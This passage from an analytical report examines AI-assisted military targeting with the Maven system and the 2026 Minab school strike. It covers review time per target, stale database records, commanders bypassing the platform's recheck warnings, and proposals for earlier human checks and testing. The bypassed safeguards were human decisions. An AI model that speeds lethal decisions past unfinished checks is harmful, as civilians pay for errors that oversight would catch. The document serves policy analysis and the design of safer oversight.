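6. Operations staff write orders for the units that will carry it out.

People can intervene at several points on this route, some of them months before any strike. A lawyer can object to a target, and a planner can leave it out. But everyone after the second step works from the same record. If the database lists a school as a barracks, the specialist picks a munition suited to a barracks and the lawyer considers the consequences of hitting one. Six people could conscientiously approve the target without any of them catching this kind of error.

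The map outlines possible targets in yellow, and friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other protected places in blue. A missing blue outline is ambiguous in the same way that "no permits found" was for the control-room operator, because the building may not be a school or may be a school that nobody recorded.

### How many minutes each target gets

CSIS reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, about ten times as many as was possible before the system existed. By 11 March, the twelfth day, Central Command had hit 5,500 targets, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), an average of about 410 a day after the first day.

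The number of people who reviewed these targets is not public. The following table shows how much time they would have had per target, under different assumptions, to review 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Keeping 20 people on duty around the clock would require a staff of 40 working 12-hour shifts.

| Assumed staffing | Time for each target |
|---|---|
| One officer approves every target in turn | 86 seconds |
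| Ten people on duty, each checking different targets | 14 minutes |
| Twenty on duty, each checking different targets | 29 minutes |
| Twenty on duty, with two people checking each target separately | 14 minutes per person |
| Twenty on duty, with a quarter of their time free for checking | 7 minutes |

An officer with 86 seconds has little more time than the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado. That may be enough time to confirm that the paperwork is complete, but not to find out that a building is now used for something else.

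For planned targets, however, staff can do most of the checking before the war. If comparing a site with a recent picture takes half an hour, checking 1,000 sites takes 500 hours, or about a month's work for three people. Some sites would take far longer, and a real list would contain more than one day's targets, but the pace of the first day alone cannot explain why nobody noticed a years-old error. A designer would have to find out what checking took place beforehand and whether anyone was required to repeat it.

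It is also unclear how much checking remains when an organisation uses the software to save staff. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven and about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000. CSIS writes that the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but the comparison it cites is evidence of productivity and does not include an error rate.

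A rough calculation suggests that removing the clerical work would not by itself have made up for the missing people. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that before such technology people spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If that was true of the 2,000 people in Iraq, they did as much analysis as 60 people working on it full time. A cell of 20 that never had to gather data could do only a third as much. However, Cukor was not describing the Iraq cell in particular, and software now does some of the analysis.

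### What happened in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers among the dead. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says a UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the attack was a war crime.

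The evidence strongly suggests that the United States was responsible. Just Security identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile, which no other country in the war is known to operate. Experts judged that fragments were consistent with a Tomahawk, and video shows one hitting the neighboring Revolutionary Guard naval base on the same day. Associated Press (2026) reported that the Trump administration had still not directly accepted blame more than 120 days later. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, testified only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

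Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound. Images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

The explanation for the mistake comes mainly from unnamed officials, because the Pentagon has not published its investigation. In March, CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore) reported that Central Command had created the target's coordinates from outdated information. The preliminary inquiry found that US forces had been striking the neighbouring base. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that a formal investigation followed.

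Later reports suggest that the military had several chances to correct the record. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not linked to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays this from the *Los Angeles Times*, adds that staff reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the database. In a July letter to the defence secretary, US senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked why the school had stayed on a preselected list of "verified targets" for years after the analyst's warning.

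The Decoder also cites a *New York Times* report that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it dates from around 2019, at least two years after the fence first appeared in satellite pictures, and should already have shown the separation. In that case, the failure was not comparing the image with the label. A newer image would have helped only if a person or software had made that comparison.

In July, CNN reported that the target-development platform had warned users to recheck old intelligence. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" while rushing to supply targets at the start of the war, according to the CNN report carried by KEYT. This claim matters most to a designer because it means the interface showed the right warning and still allowed the approval. It is unclear whether the officers who gave final approval saw the warnings.

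Bloomberg reported in September on an unreleased internal Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a summary of the investigation in a partisan newsletter, lists flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI as contributing causes. Its headline makes a stronger claim than this list by naming only AI.

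Other reporting supports the claim about staff cuts. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that in 2025 the Trump administration ended a Pentagon programme that had called for real-time mapping of where civilians were. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm shrank from ten people to one. Looking for places like the school was part of the work, though neither report proves that a full team would have found it.

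### What part the AI played

AI's role is the least settled part of this account. EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, reports that Maven recommended the school site as a target. Pentagon officials say Maven does not independently select or remove targets. Both statements could be true, because people can add a site to the database, software can rank it highly years later, and a person can then approve it.

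Accounts also conflict on what Anthropic's language model Claude did inside Maven at the time. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Defense One describes it as a sophisticated interface that helps people use Maven's other parts and does not recommend targets directly. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Anyone investigating the strike would need the system's logs to determine which account is correct.

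The unpublished Pentagon inquiry leaves the AI's role unresolved, according to EconoTimes. Pentagon policy requires people to select all targets, Defense One notes. The retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision in this case.

The AI could have contributed to the error even though a person made the final call, as a person also did in every error of commission described so far, from the students' flight simulator to the coding agents. If the reports are right, people made the first mistake before the war, when they mislabelled the building and failed to correct it. Software could still have made matters worse by moving the target through the remaining steps faster than anyone checked it. Defense One concludes that it did, but infers this from the outcome. The reports of bypassed warnings are consistent with that conclusion, but also with the simpler explanation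 that commanders under pressure would have skipped the check with any software.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon earlier in the year would not have changed this. According to CSIS, the company refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon responded by labelling it a "Supply Chain Risk". The restriction on fully autonomous weapons does not apply to a strike that a person approved.

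### Changes to the procedure

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military added more publicly available information about civilian activity and strengthened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

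A tool that flags conflicts could have caught a label that contradicted the picture beside it. But Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. An operator who discovers that a building is a school may stop the strike but leave the wrong entry in place for the next planner, much as a wrong entry remained after the analyst's note in 2019. The correction has to reach the shared record and should cancel every approval that relied on the old entry.

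More warnings will also achieve little if commanders can dismiss them as easily as before. A stronger design would reject an old target until someone has rechecked it, as Terraform rejects a stale plan. A senior officer might need to override the block in an emergency, but the system could require and record that officer's evidence for the target's current use. It is unclear from the public descriptions whether the new flags block approval or only advise against it.

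Using AI to verify intelligence adds little protection if it relies on the same database as the AI that helps turn that intelligence into targets. The added public information matters because a school's website or a street photograph does not depend on what the Defense Intelligence Agency recorded.

### Whether final approval comes too late

Elise Annett and James Giordano, researchers at the US National Defense University, argue that asking a person to approve a strike is the wrong safeguard. In *Synthesized Command & Control*, a Breaking Defense opinion article, they write that this comes "far too late". Algorithms may already have positioned forces and ranked targets, so the person can choose only from the options that remain. Requiring approval for every earlier step would restore control but give up the speed that makes AI attractive.

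A 2019 raid in Syria illustrates the first part of this argument. While US special forces attacked the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike. It killed two men and maimed a third. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes them as farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected the survivor's claim. The commander made the decision to strike, but it arose because the software had detected the vehicle. The software was correct that a vehicle was there, but the detection did not establish who was inside.

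Annett and Giordano propose to build the commander's intentions into the software from the start, an approach they call Synthesized Command and Control. They borrow an idea from signal processing, in which a filter strengthens some frequencies and weakens others. An AI system's behaviour, *A(f)*, has slow-changing parts, such as policy and the aims of the mission, and fast-changing parts, such as reactions to a new threat. A weighting function, *W(f)*, determines how strongly each part counts. Applying it to the behaviour gives *S(f)*, what the system actually does, or, if the filter works in the usual way:

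*S(f)* = *W(f)* × *A(f)*

A rule against striking schools would be one of the slow parts and keep its full weight however urgent the situation, while the choice between two aircraft would be one of the fast parts, which the system could change from minute to minute. People would control the system by setting the weights and limits beforehand.

This proposal resembles the limits that the control-room operator sets in advance and has the same weakness, and Minab shows how serious that weakness can be. The military had already recorded its intention to spare schools in no-strike lists, but the lists did not protect this school because the records described it as part of a base. A weighting function would have applied the rule to the same wrong description. Annett and Giordano report no test of their proposal and do not explain how a commander would translate "take care near civilians" into weights.

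The military argues that people should stay at the point of approval because they are legally and morally responsible, and because AI leaves them better prepared. Cooper has said that AI does in seconds what used to take planners hours or days. Stanley argues that people who stare at screens for 16 hours get tired and miss things, and research on vigilance supports this. A former senior defence official who saw Stanley's demonstration told DefenseScoop that viewers would wrongly conclude that AI was running the war.

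These arguments address the fear of a machine that fires by itself, but Annett and Giordano are worried about how much is left for a person to decide. Their criticism justifies moving some human effort earlier. The Minab case suggests asking for a person's judgement when a building enters the target list and each time its record grows old. Final approval would still be useful for catching later changes, such as a crowd gathering outside a correctly identified base.

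### Advice to commanders and the missing measurements

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, CSET, offers commanders more practical advice on systems of this kind. Its framework covers whether the system suits the task, whether the data support its conclusions, and how well people and machine work together. It warns that a tool that seems easy to use can lead an organisation to make hasty decisions with too few people. Its five recommendations are:

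- Set the times, places and conditions in which staff may use the system.
- Train operators, and examine those involved in lethal operations before they qualify.
- Certify units regularly and share their performance figures with the people who test the system.
- Appoint an officer in each unit responsible for the sound use of AI.
- Record the system's flaws and the users' mistakes.

The first recommendation would let a commander use Maven freely to track ships, for example, but require a new picture before any strike on a building in a town. The last recommendation depends on records that the military may not keep. Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* reports that after a senior official boasted that AI had helped find targets for strikes in Iraq in February 2024, Central Command said it "did not know" whether AI had been involved. Without a list of the strikes that used AI, the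 military cannot calculate how often its operators caught the AI's mistakes.

Outsiders cannot do the calculation either, because the number of US strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven's algorithms assisted is classified (Shabibi, 2026). *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi's analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, therefore examines Somalia, where the military introduced Maven in December 2017. It finds increased civilian harm and no evidence that the system reduced it. These findings count against the claim that faster targeting with AI has already proved more precise, but they do not show that the AI caused the increase in harm, since the number and kind of strikes may also have changed.

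The March 2026 memo that made Maven a permanent Pentagon programme promised "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and clear accountability for performance. When DefenseScoop asked about the system's use, the Pentagon declined to answer, citing operational security, and Palantir referred the questions to the Pentagon. Some secrecy is reasonable, because an enemy who knew which errors operators miss could exploit them.

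A unit could still test itself in an exercise without revealing anything. Testers could add former military buildings that are now schools, clinics or homes to a practice target list, and put evidence of the change where the staff can access it. The staff would work at the pace of a real first day. If the testers added 29 such buildings and the staff found them all, the result would support a claim that the staff catch at least 90 per cent of errors of that kind. Testers should also count how many real military targets the staff wrongly removed, and repeat the exercise with the warnings switched on and a commander demanding more targets.
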